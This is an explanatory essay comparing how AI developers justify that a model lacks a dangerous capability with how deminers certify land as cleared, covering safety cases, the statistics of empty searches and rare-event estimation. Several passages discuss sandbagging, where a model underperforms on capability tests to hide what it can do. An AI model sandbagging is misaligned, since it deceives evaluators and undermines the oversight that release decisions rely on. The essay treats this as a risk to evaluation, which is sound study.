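# How to Justify a Claim That an AI Model Lacks a Dangerous Capability

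## What it means to claim that something is absent

An absence claim is a claim that something dangerous is not present, within stated limits. AI developers make one when they argue that a new model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability (one that could enable severe harm), such as finding and exploiting flaws in protected computer systems. Deminers make one when they return a former minefield to the people who farm it. International standards for demining go back to the 1990s, so deminers have had some thirty years to argue about what such a claim should guarantee, while AI developers have had only a few.

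Deminers and AI evaluators mostly have the same evidence to show for their work, a search that found nothing. Finding one mine refutes the claim that a field holds none, and one successful break-in refutes the claim that a model cannot break in, but no number of empty searches can prove either claim. A metal detector can pass over a mine a hundred times without registering it if the mine contains too little metal, and a model that has failed a hundred times might succeed with a prompt that nobody tried. Empty searches can only make presence less likely. How much less depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search finds the target if the target is there. If that probability is zero, the search provides no evidence of absence, however long it took.

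The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), which maintains the international standards, includes this condition in its test for releasing land. If a team has found no evidence of mines, *Land Release* (2009, amended February 2019) requires it to show that its effort could reasonably be expected to have found some if there were any.

### Safety cases and the argument from inability

The usual proposal for setting out such a claim in AI is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the developer has met it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary model,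 the objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, that rests on the claim that the model cannot cause the harm in question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* (2024) observes that anyone who cites poor test scores as a reason for calm is already making this argument. The template applies the argument to cyber risk. It first divides the risk into "risk models", each with an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In one example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks test tasks to represent each risk model,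 runs the tests, and explains why the results are good enough to rely on.

Four terms do most of the work here.

- A **capability** is something a model can do under some set of conditions, whether or not it ordinarily does it. A model that refuses to write attack code, then writes it when the user rewords the request, has the capability.
- A **capability evaluation** is a test of whether a model can do a task, or a simpler task that stands in for it. A tester might give the model a program with a known flaw and count how many times in fifty attempts it gets in.
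- A **proxy task** is the stand-in. Nobody wants to let a model loose on a real power station, so testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system and brings back a hidden string of text as proof.
- **Elicitation** is the effort to get a model's best performance out of it. A model that fails an exercise on the first try may pass when the tester gives it a command line, twenty more tries and some training on old exercises.

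An inability argument can go wrong at each of these points. The proxy may be harder than the real task, or hard in a different way, so the Institute asks for expert judgement or baseline experiments to connect the two. The developer may not try hard enough to elicit the capability. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test, whether by its own strategy or because someone trained it to. The template also lets the developer test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system incapable of the easy attacks is very likely incapable of the hard ones. That reasoning is sound only if the attacks people rank as easy are also the easy ones for a model.

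The AI Security Institute considers the inability argument a good one for systems of low enough capability, but not a general solution. It expects confidence in the argument to drop as test scores approach the threshold at which a system would count as dangerous. Past that point, a developer needs other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. Those arguments usually contain absence claims too. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to do harm on its own.

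### How deminers release land

Land release is the process of surveying or clearing suspected land until an authority declares it free of mines, within stated limits. The work usually starts with cheap methods and moves to expensive ones. UNMAS does not require this order, but national standards such as *Land Release* (2024), from Sri Lanka's National Mine Action Centre, make it the normal practice.

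The first step is a non-technical survey, in which surveyors judge whether land is mined without searching the ground. They talk to villagers and former soldiers, read military maps and look at who uses the land and for what. If they find only indirect evidence, such as good farmland lying idle or an accident that nobody can place exactly, they record a suspected hazardous area. If they find direct evidence, such as a visible mine or an accident at a known spot, they record a confirmed hazardous area. Fear alone and lack of access do not count as evidence. If surveyors find no evidence to support the original suspicion about land already recorded as hazardous, the authority "cancels" that land without sending in deminers.

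The next step is technical survey, in which deminers, dogs or machines physically search part of the suspected area to confirm that it contains mines or find out where they stop. In Cambodia, *Land Release*, a 2014 standard of the Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority (CMAA), calls for search lanes no more than 25 metres apart, and closer together where mines are sparse. The results can overturn evidence that looked solid. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an UNMAS advisory note, gives an example set in a fictional country but based on field experience. A survey team saw mines from a safe distance and recorded a confirmed hazardous area, but when the lanes reached the mines, they turned out to be empty casings. Land released through technical survey is recorded as "reduced".

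Deminers then clear the remaining land. They search all of a defined area to a depth set in the contract and remove every specified hazard they find. CMAA's *Clearance Requirements*, also from 2014, sets a minimum depth of 13 centimetres for anti-personnel mines and 30 for anti-tank mines, measured from the original surface of the ground to the top of the mine. Deminers must also test every day that their detectors reach the required depth.

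There are also two kinds of quality checks. Quality assurance covers the organisation, which the authority accredits beforehand and monitors while it works. Quality control covers the product, meaning the land and the reports about it. In Sri Lanka, nobody may hand land over to a community until the result has been certified through this process.

Handover is the formal return of responsibility for the land from the demining organisation to the government, the community or the landowner. UNMAS lists what the accompanying file contains, including what the team did and where, the area and depth it covered, the equipment it used, which devices it found and where, and any accidents. The Cambodian form needs at least four signatories, including the operator and someone who will use the land. It also has a space for uncleared patches, and gives as examples a pond, an animal yard and the ground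 under a house.

Deminers call the danger that remains after this work "residual risk". It is the risk left after all reasonable effort has been made, meaning that more resources would be unreasonable for the results expected. The UNMAS note gives several reasons why explosives stay behind. Surveyors may never have asked the women or children who knew where the explosives were. The detector may be unable to register a particular device, a landslide may have moved it, or someone may have made a mistake.

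### What the certificate covers

No one certifies, at any stage, that a field has no mines in it. For cleared land, the certificate covers the removal of specified hazards from a specified area to a specified depth. For cancelled and reduced land it covers even less, only the survey's conclusion that there was no evidence of contamination. UNMAS nevertheless requires the same level of confidence for all three kinds of land. The official who signs a completion certificate confirms two things an official can know, that the paperwork is in order and that the work met the required standard.

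Countries make the same form of claim about landmines. The treaty that bans anti-personnel mines obliges its members to destroy all such mines in the areas where they know or suspect them to be. It does not oblige them to search every square metre of their territory, and the Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Reflections and understandings on the implementation and completion of Article 5* (2018) is firm that "mine-free" is not one of the treaty's terms. By 2006 governments were announcing completion in so many different wordings that the members agreed on a model text. In its first half, a state declares that it has destroyed all anti-personnel mines in the areas where it knew or suspected they lay, and gives the date. In the second half, the state commits to report any previously unknown mined areas that come to light, keep civilians out and destroy the mines as an urgent priority.

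The limits can be revised. Depth makes little sense as a measure inside a ruined building, and in 2018 the definition of clearance grew to include "other agreed parameters" besides depth. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) describes the wider definition as better suited to towns, and the *National Technical Standards and Guidelines* (2025) of South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority includes it. The international framework is changing again. UNMAS's *Summary Report 29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors* (2026) lists a plenary session on implementing a new version.

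A bounded claim can be true and still leave people in danger. In another of the fictional cases in the UNMAS note, a mine is found near a village where deminers had worked. The operator's reports gave the exact boundaries of the job, so investigators could establish that the mine lay outside them and that the operator had not missed it. The authority then reviewed its rules for deciding which land to cancel. The limits of a claim therefore have to fit how people will use the land. Cambodia ties the clearance depth to the planned use and reviews it if the plan changes.

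### The same limits for a model

Unlike mine clearance, an evaluation removes nothing. A developer who tests a model and finds no dangerous capability is like a surveyor who has found no evidence of mines, and should make an equally modest claim. The claim should also state what the tests covered, just as a claim that land is clear states the area and depth searched.

Suppose a developer has tested version 2.1 of a model. The developer might make the bounded claim that, until 30 September, version 2.1 with a command line and web search will not enable someone to break into an electricity company's control systems if that person has no security training and spends at most $10,000 on model use and computing. The figures are invented, but each corresponds to something that deminers write down.

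| Limit | Cleared field | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm | Anti-personnel mines | Break-in to an electricity company's control systems |
| Which users | People using the land as planned, for instance for farming | People without security training |
| Which area, or which tools | Inside the recorded boundary | Command line and web search |
| How deep, or how much money and computing | 13 centimetres | $10,000 |
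| Which version | The ground as the deminers left it | Version 2.1, with no further training |
| What date | Date of completion, with duties if more mines appear | Until 30 September |

Limits on money and computing work like the depth limit in mine clearance. Just as a mine at 40 centimetres does not falsify a claim about the top 13, an ability that emerges only after a million dollars' worth of elicitation does not falsify a claim limited to $10,000 worth. The danger outside the limit is still real, and someone has to deal with it in another way. The expiry date has a precedent in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, where the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus the gains from a stated amount of extra training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

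The claim that a model "cannot do cyberattacks", by contrast, specifies no user, budget or date, and "cyberattack" covers everything from a deceptive email to the sabotage of a power grid. Taken literally, the claim was already false of leading systems in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues noted that existing models could help conduct such attacks. If the term is interpreted loosely, no test can refute the claim, because its defender can always answer that whatever the model did was not a real cyberattack. The bounded version is more useful because a tester with $10,000 and a few untrained volunteers could try to refute it.

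Limits are also easy to abuse. A developer could limit a claim to whatever tests the model happened to fail, which would make the claim true but irrelevant. If anyone with a free account can use the model, a claim that covers only people without security training leaves out the users most likely to do damage. The remedy is to set the limits according to how people will use the model, as in the Cambodian example.

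### Where mines and capabilities differ

The most basic difference is that a capability has no location. UNMAS describes the physical problem of contamination as "essentially a geographical one", so deminers can mark out a field, search it strip by strip and say what share of it they have covered. There is no comparable map of the things a user might ask a model to do, so there is no obvious sense in which testers have covered four fifths of them.

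Models also improve after testing, because many people are trying to get more out of them with better prompts, better tools and further training. Minefields can change too, and CMAA warns that moving soil in swamps and on riverbanks can leave mines deeper than they were laid, but nobody is working to make old mines more dangerous.

A model may also behave differently when tested. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, would make a capability harder to find, and the AI Security Institute expected this worry to grow as models became more capable. The closest parallel in demining is probably the anti-handling device, which South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority defines as a part of a mine, or an attachment to it, that activates when someone tampers with it. Unlike sandbagging, such a device does not make the mine harder to find during an inspection, though it does make it more dangerous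 to the searcher.

Finally, a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can be copied, and anyone who has them has the model. While the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, it can restrict who uses the model and with what tools, and it can withdraw a version when the claim expires. Someone with a copy can train the model further, spend any amount on it and keep using it for years. If the developer then discovers a capability it had missed, it cannot get the copies back, whereas a government that discovers a forgotten minefield can still fence it off and send in a team.

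## The mathematics of a search that finds nothing

The value of an empty search depends on the detection probability, d, and on the prior, p, which is the chance, judged before the search, that the target is there.

If 500 of 1,000 fields hold one mine each, and a search finds a mine nine times in ten, it will find 450 mines and miss 50. It will also find nothing in the 500 fields without mines. So of the 550 fields where the search finds nothing, 50 (9%) still hold a mine.

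The general formula comes from the same count. A search comes up empty either because it missed a target, with probability p(1 − d), or because there was no target, with probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd. The chance that a target remains is the missed part of that total:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, it gives 0.05/0.55, the same 9%.

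The prior, p, matters as much as the detector. If nine in ten fields contain a mine, a field still has a 47% chance of containing one after the same empty search. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 0.1%. Trials with planted targets can measure d, but p has to come from what people knew before the search. For an AI model, d is the chance that the tests would have exposed the capability if the model had it. This chance depends on elicitation as well as the choice of tasks.

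The formula can also update a map of possible locations. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe using it to look for an airliner that disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. They represented the possible positions of the wreck by 75,000 points, each with a probability. For each of four unsuccessful searches, they multiplied every point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This moved probability from places that searchers had covered well to places they had covered badly. The next search, guided by the new map, found the wreck within a week. Unlike the wreck, a mine or a capability may not exist, so an empty search can also raise the probability that there is nothing to find.

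### Repeated searches and shared blind spots

Searching again helps a great deal if each miss is an independent accident, as when a tired deminer swings the detector too fast. With n searches, the chance of missing a mine that is there falls from 1 − d to (1 − d)ⁿ. In the example, the chance that a mine remains drops from 9% after one empty search to 1% after two and 0.1% after three.

Now suppose that 5% of mines contain too little metal for the detector to register. If the detector finds about 95% of the rest, it still finds 90% of mines overall, so the first search again leaves a 9% chance that a mine is present. Further searches with the same detector eventually rule out all but the low-metal mines, so the chance levels off at 0.025/0.525, or about 4.8%.

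| Empty searches | Chance of a mine if misses are independent | Chance of a mine if the detector cannot register 5% of mines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.8% |

The two columns agree after one search, so someone who knows only that the detector finds 90% of mines cannot tell which column applies.

The search for Air France Flight 447 had a blind spot of this kind. Two ships listened for the flight recorders' locator beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the ships seem to have passed over the crash site. If the beacons had failed, another month of listening would not have found the wreck. The published reply, *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), accepts that it would have been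 better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of each wreck position together. The silence would then have been partly evidence that the wreck was elsewhere and partly evidence that the beacons had failed.

A battery of AI tests can share a blind spot too. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and the model fails ten tests, each of which would expose the capability nine times in ten. If the misses are independent, the remaining chance that the model has the capability is one in ten billion. But if all ten tests use the same supporting software, which cuts the model off before it can finish a long task, and 5% of capable models would fail every test for that reason, the remaining chance is 4.8%. Sandbagging has the same effect, since a model that recognises tests and underperforms on them can fail ten as easily as one. Failing an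 eleventh test of the same kind would barely lower the figure. A test without that weakness, with a 50% chance of exposing the capability when the other ten cannot, would halve the figure to 2.4% if the model failed it too.

Hiring a separate team to write the extra test may not be enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar approach in software engineering, in which several teams write the same program separately so that one version can cover for another's faults. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a capability that is hard for one team of test designers to elicit will probably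 be hard for the next.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Testers often do not know d, but they know how many times the model tried and failed. If the model succeeds with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that probability is 5%. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred failures in a row give a bound of about 1%.

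The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives this reading for self-driving cars. The 95% is easy to misread as the chance that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without a prior.

A bound of 1% may also be far too weak. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will fail 300 attempts in a row about 74% of the time. But if users make 10,000 attempts after release, they can expect about ten successes, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. To keep the chance of any success in those 10,000 attempts to 5% or less, the success rate must be below about one in 195,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 584,000 failures in a row, or 58 test attempts for every attempt expected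 from users. Yet *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

Even the 1% bound holds only if the attempts are independent. Three hundred attempts might be 30 tries at each of ten exercises. If the model either can or cannot do a given exercise, repeated tries add little to the first. As evidence about exercises outside the set, the 300 attempts then count as closer to ten, and ten failures give a bound of 26%.

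*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that passing more tests can lower an assessor's confidence in software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars if the test results may be correlated. A reliable program will tend to produce a long run without failures, but an unreliable one can too if each test nearly repeats the one before. An assessor who allows for this and starts with too little confidence in the program will eventually become less confident as the failure-free results accumulate. In some of the paper's scenarios, the assessor would have been more confident after a few failures than after none.

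The attempts must also be representative of what users will do. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by defining reliability as the chance that a model completes its next n tasks without failure when the tasks come from a stated "operational profile". The profile gives the probability of each kind of task in practice, so it depends on who the users are. A bound based on untrained volunteers' prompts is therefore weak evidence about a skilled attacker, who will drop whatever fails and try something else.

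### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can conclude from watching a program whose failure could kill people run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The most often quoted requirement for such software, the one for civil airliners, was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. To have an even chance of running for the next billion hours without failing, a program must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

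The same applies to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which sets a limit of one in ten million per year on events that kill 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, confirming that limit directly at 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation, added up across all copies of the system, without such an event.

Fixing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so each later fix removes a rarer one and improves the program less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) can expect something similar, since the tricks they find first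 tend to be the ones that work most often.

A good track record gives only limited support to a new claim. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer initially considered every success rate equally likely, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So if a developer's last ten absence claims all held up, the next one has an 11/12 chance of holding up, assuming the new model resembles the old ones.

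Some readers took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never proposed one and that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the testing software works and whether it judges the results correctly. Similarly, the results of half a million automated attempts to attack an AI model are only as reliable as the program that grades them. If the grader does not recognise a certain kind of successful attack, it will count those attacks as failures.

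### Conservative Bayesian methods

If testing alone cannot justify the claim, the assessor can add what they knew beforehand. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough to do that. The assessor has to make up some of the details, and when a test has produced no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on them.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids those details. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Many priors fit such a statement, and the assessor claims only the result that follows from the least favourable of them.

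Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at one hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the road test must roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the test must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

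The method also shows how much of a result's apparent strength can come from the shape of an ordinary prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges, and assumes the worst within each, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on the ranges.

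Conservative methods therefore only partly answer Littlewood and Strigini. They reduce the testing needed when there is good evidence from elsewhere, and they show when a conclusion depends on invented detail, but they do not supply the missing evidence. In the car example, no number of clean miles can justify confidence in a rate better than the assessor's original target. Salako and Muhammad themselves say that, for very high reliability, the partial prior will strongly influence the result. An assessor of self-driving cars might justify a strong prior by verifying a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. It is hard to think of a component in a language model that would similarly support the claim that the model cannot write attack code.

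### Learning from near misses

The 3/n rule counts every failed attempt the same. Testers can get more information than that from a language model, because it produces text by drawing at random from many possible continuations. A harmful answer that never appears in the test can still have a small probability that testers can measure.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use those probabilities to forecast what will happen at larger scale. In one experiment they generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get a model to reveal how to make it. For each query they measured the probability of a harmful answer. They then took the ten highest probabilities from a small sample of the queries and plotted them on a scale where extreme values often fall along a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the risk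 from the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they reassure the developer. Across their tests of worst-query risk, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

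Several groups have published other ways of reaching rare behaviours. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps and multiply their probabilities. They start with randomly generated prompts, keep the fraction that produces the most extreme responses, search for more prompts at least as extreme, and repeat. If they kept the top tenth each time, four rounds would reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies probabilities over successive levels, and addresses events as rare as one in a billion.

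*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written answers. It uses signals from inside the model to judge which beginnings are more likely to lead to the rare event, and samples more from those. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on inputs that tend to cause errors, then corrects its estimates for this selection. For models that make between one and ten errors per 10,000 tasks, its estimates have a standard error of about 1% of the error rate.

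These methods improve on counting failures, but their results apply only to the kind of prompts tested. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities do not estimate how often something will happen in use, and found that the figures varied substantially with the prompt distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and note that real adversaries may adapt. They checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test.

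The methods also need a measure of partial progress. This is easy to get when the outcome is the length of an answer or the probability of a particular sentence. It is harder for a task with many steps, such as breaking into an electricity company, because a model that never gets past the second step gives little indication of how close it came to finishing. If the model is sandbagging, it may not produce near misses either.

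### Six standard deviations from the mines

Deminers face a similar problem at the edge of a minefield, where they must decide how far beyond the last mine to search. The extra strip is called the fade-out, and many programmes set its width by rule of thumb. Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, proposed in *Counter-IED Report* (2026) calculating the width instead.

Clearance teams commonly record where they find each device. Keeley proposes calculating the mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary) of the distances between finds. Deminers would then clear to a distance of six standard deviations. If the distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, 99.9999998% of items should fall within the cleared area. Keeley compares the remainder with a tolerable risk of one in a million per year, a rule of thumb from industries such as nuclear power,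 where operators must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Deminers could clear the same strip around an area that dogs have marked as mined, in case the dogs drew the boundary too tightly.

This approach is attractive because survey and clearance would have to meet the same numerical standard. Current standards do not require a number. UNMAS's *Risk Management in Mine Action* (2019) allows criteria in figures or words, and treats the residual risk on released land as tolerable once deminers have made all reasonable effort. Two organisations could both meet that test and leave quite different levels of risk.

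The weak point is the assumption that the distribution is normal. In a normal distribution, about two items in a billion lie more than six standard deviations from the mean. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality still applies to any distribution with a finite standard deviation, but it guarantees only that at most 1/k² of items lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. For k = 6, that limit is 1/36, or 2.8%, about 14 million times the normal figure. To guarantee this way that they miss at most one item in a million, deminers would have to clear to 1,000 standard deviations.

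Chebyshev's figure is a worst case, and the share of outliers in real minefields is probably much lower. But there are good reasons to doubt that the distances follow a bell curve. Distances cannot be negative, and a few mines can lie far from the rest. If mines lay at random along a line, the gaps between them would follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. About one gap in 1,100 would then exceed the mean by more than six standard deviations. A modest set of records cannot settle how common outliers are. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent finds with no outliers show only that outliers make up less than about 0.1% of the total. Deminers can also record only the mines they have found, so the data used to set the boundary omit any mine beyond the searched area.

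Keeley acknowledges that someone still has to check the idea against records of real finds. Jones and colleagues also extended a curve beyond their data, but they compared their forecasts with larger sets of queries and published the errors. Demining programmes with good records could do the same by calculating a boundary from some of their finds and counting how many of the others lie outside it.

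The chance that an item lies outside the boundary is a share of items, while one in a million per year is a risk to a person, so the two can't be compared directly. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many items there were, how often people walk on the land outside, and how likely a device is to explode when they do. A thousand mines, each with a one in a million chance of lying outside, leave a one in a thousand chance that at least one does. The yearly risk is zero if nobody goes there, but it may be well above one in a million if a family ploughs the land every spring. Keeley also notes that removing only 80% of the contamination can increase the risk if people then start using the land. The calculation also leaves out any mine that deminers missed inside the boundary.

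The threshold makes more sense for a whole country, where the figures are casualties per person per year. Lao PDR had 47 casualties from mines and other explosives in 2023, in a population of just under 8 million. One in a million would be about 8, so the actual number was about six times the tolerable level, which Keeley presents as a case for continued funding. But all 47 casualties were in seven provinces, where one in a million would be about 3 a year, so the rate there was nearly 16 times the tolerable level. The result therefore depends heavily on which population is counted, and even a provincial average can hide a few villages where the risk is much higher.

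Keeley writes that the boundary method suits cluster munition strikes and large, fairly dense minefields, and becomes less suitable as the number of finds falls. It does not work for "nuisance" mines, where someone has laid one or two to harass people, because there is no pattern to measure. For those, Keeley suggests asking why people want to use a piece of land and planning the clearance around that use.

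## Indirect evidence from records, witnesses and inference

Deminers first estimate how likely land is to be mined through non-technical survey, which relies on evidence such as records and witness interviews. This evidence is sometimes so convincing that they never search the land. AI developers reason similarly when they argue that a model is too small to be dangerous, or that it never saw the dangerous material in training.

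### Cancelling land without searching it

UNMAS leaves the criteria for cancelling suspected land to each country, but its 2021 note on all reasonable effort gives examples of what they might be. A country could cancel land if any of the following is true:

- People have cultivated it for a set period, such as three years, to a set depth, such as 10 centimetres. The landowner and at least two other informants must confirm this.
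- People and vehicles have used it moderately or heavily for a set period, such as several months.
- Builders have worked on it for a set period, such as three months, and to a set depth, such as a metre, without an accident.

These criteria treat ordinary use of the land as an accidental search. A farmer who has ploughed a field for three years has repeatedly tested it with a tool that would probably have set off a shallow anti-personnel mine. But a plough that reaches 10 centimetres provides little evidence about a mine at 12, however many seasons the farmer ploughs. Farmers also choose where to plough. If the family has always avoided one corner of the field, three good harvests are no evidence about that corner, so the surveyor has to ask exactly which ground people have worked.

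Surveyors also need criteria for recording land as hazardous. In UNMAS's examples, a villager's testimony can justify recording a suspected hazardous area if someone writes it down, the villager signs a map, and two other witnesses sign in support. A surveyor who has confirmed an area as hazardous because of a single visible mine should look for more evidence before deciding where the area ends.

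Minefield records count as direct evidence if earlier operations have shown them to be reliable, but only as indirect evidence if nobody has checked them. Even accurate records go out of date. In one of UNMAS's fictional cases, both armies had recorded their minefields, but peacekeepers then removed some of the mines and kept few notes. Surveyors had to plot every record on a map, visit each place, and ask the people living nearby what had happened since.

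UNMAS calls this combining of sources "triangulation". It wants surveyors to compare documents, photographs and satellite images with what women, men, girls and boys say, since people who use the land differently know different things about it. The sources have to be independent for this to work. If three villagers all heard about a mine from the same person, their accounts count as only one source.

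### The cost of suspecting too much

Deminers clear a great deal of land that has no mines in it. GICHD's *A Study of Mechanical Application in Demining* (2004) compiled data from 15 programmes that had physically cleared a total of 292 square kilometres. Only 2% of that land was contaminated.

People often quote the 2% figure without explaining that GICHD counted each mine or other item as one square metre of contaminated ground. The figure is therefore about 6.1 million items divided by 292 million square metres. A minefield with one mine in every ten square metres would count as only 10% contaminated, although deminers would have to clear all of it. Iran reported about two thirds of the items, and without it the figure falls to 0.9%. Individual programmes ranged from 0.02% in Croatia to 9.48% in northern Iraq.

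A better measure of wasted effort is the share of suspected areas that turn out to have no mines. The same study reports that deminers in Croatia used machines in 167 suspected areas in 2002, and 104 of them (62%) turned out to have none. UNMAS describes a similar case in one of its fictional countries, where deminers found no mines in over 60% of the areas they cleared in five years. The authority had expected many empty areas because the mines were thinly scattered, but it decided that this was too many and set out to improve its surveys.

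National estimates were often inflated too. According to Landmine Monitor (2005), Mauritania claimed that mines and other explosives affected 230,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, and nobody knew what the claim was based on. In Cambodia, a 2004 evaluation suggested that little more than 10% of the estimated area might need systematic clearance. Downs (2009) writes in *Survey and Land Release* that most suspected land usually contains no mines.

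One reason is that surveyors have more to fear from drawing an area too small than too large. If they leave out a strip with a mine in it, someone may lose a leg and people will know who drew the line, whereas the harm from including 50 hectares of safe farmland is spread among people who may never learn of the mistake. In 2009 Mike Creighton of GICHD listed fear of liability as one reason operators clear land without mines and one reason donors do not press them to stop. GICHD (2008) also mentions fear of violating the mine ban treaty and the lack of incentive to be efficient.

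Other causes have little to do with blame. GICHD's *A Guide to Land Release* (2011) describes national surveys carried out quickly by people with little technical experience. A database turns their rough guesses into professional-looking maps, and clearance teams then hesitate to change the boundaries. Many contracts specify the area to clear and pay only for that, so the contractor gains nothing by showing that half of it is safe. Some operators even choose to clear land without evidence of mines, because they measure success by square metres cleared and safe land produces "easy statistics".

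This caution leaves people near other minefields at risk for longer because, as Lardner (2008) points out in *The GICHD Land Release Project*, deminers working on land without mines are not working on land that has them. Suppose a province has ten suspected fields, four of which contain mines, and its team can clear two a year. Clearing all ten takes five years. If a good survey cancels the six without mines, the team can finish in two. Written criteria help surveyors cancel fields, because a surveyor who can show evidence of three years of ploughing and three signatures has some defence if a mine turns up later.

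AI developers also sometimes act on suspicion, which is equivalent to recording a suspected hazardous area. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) gives two examples. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

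Developers, however, have more reason than surveyors to suspect too little. A developer that suspects its own model pays for the extra safeguards and may lose customers, while a surveyor who marks too much land as suspect passes the cost on to others. A developer's indirect arguments for absence therefore deserve closer scrutiny than a surveyor's.

### Size, computing and general scores

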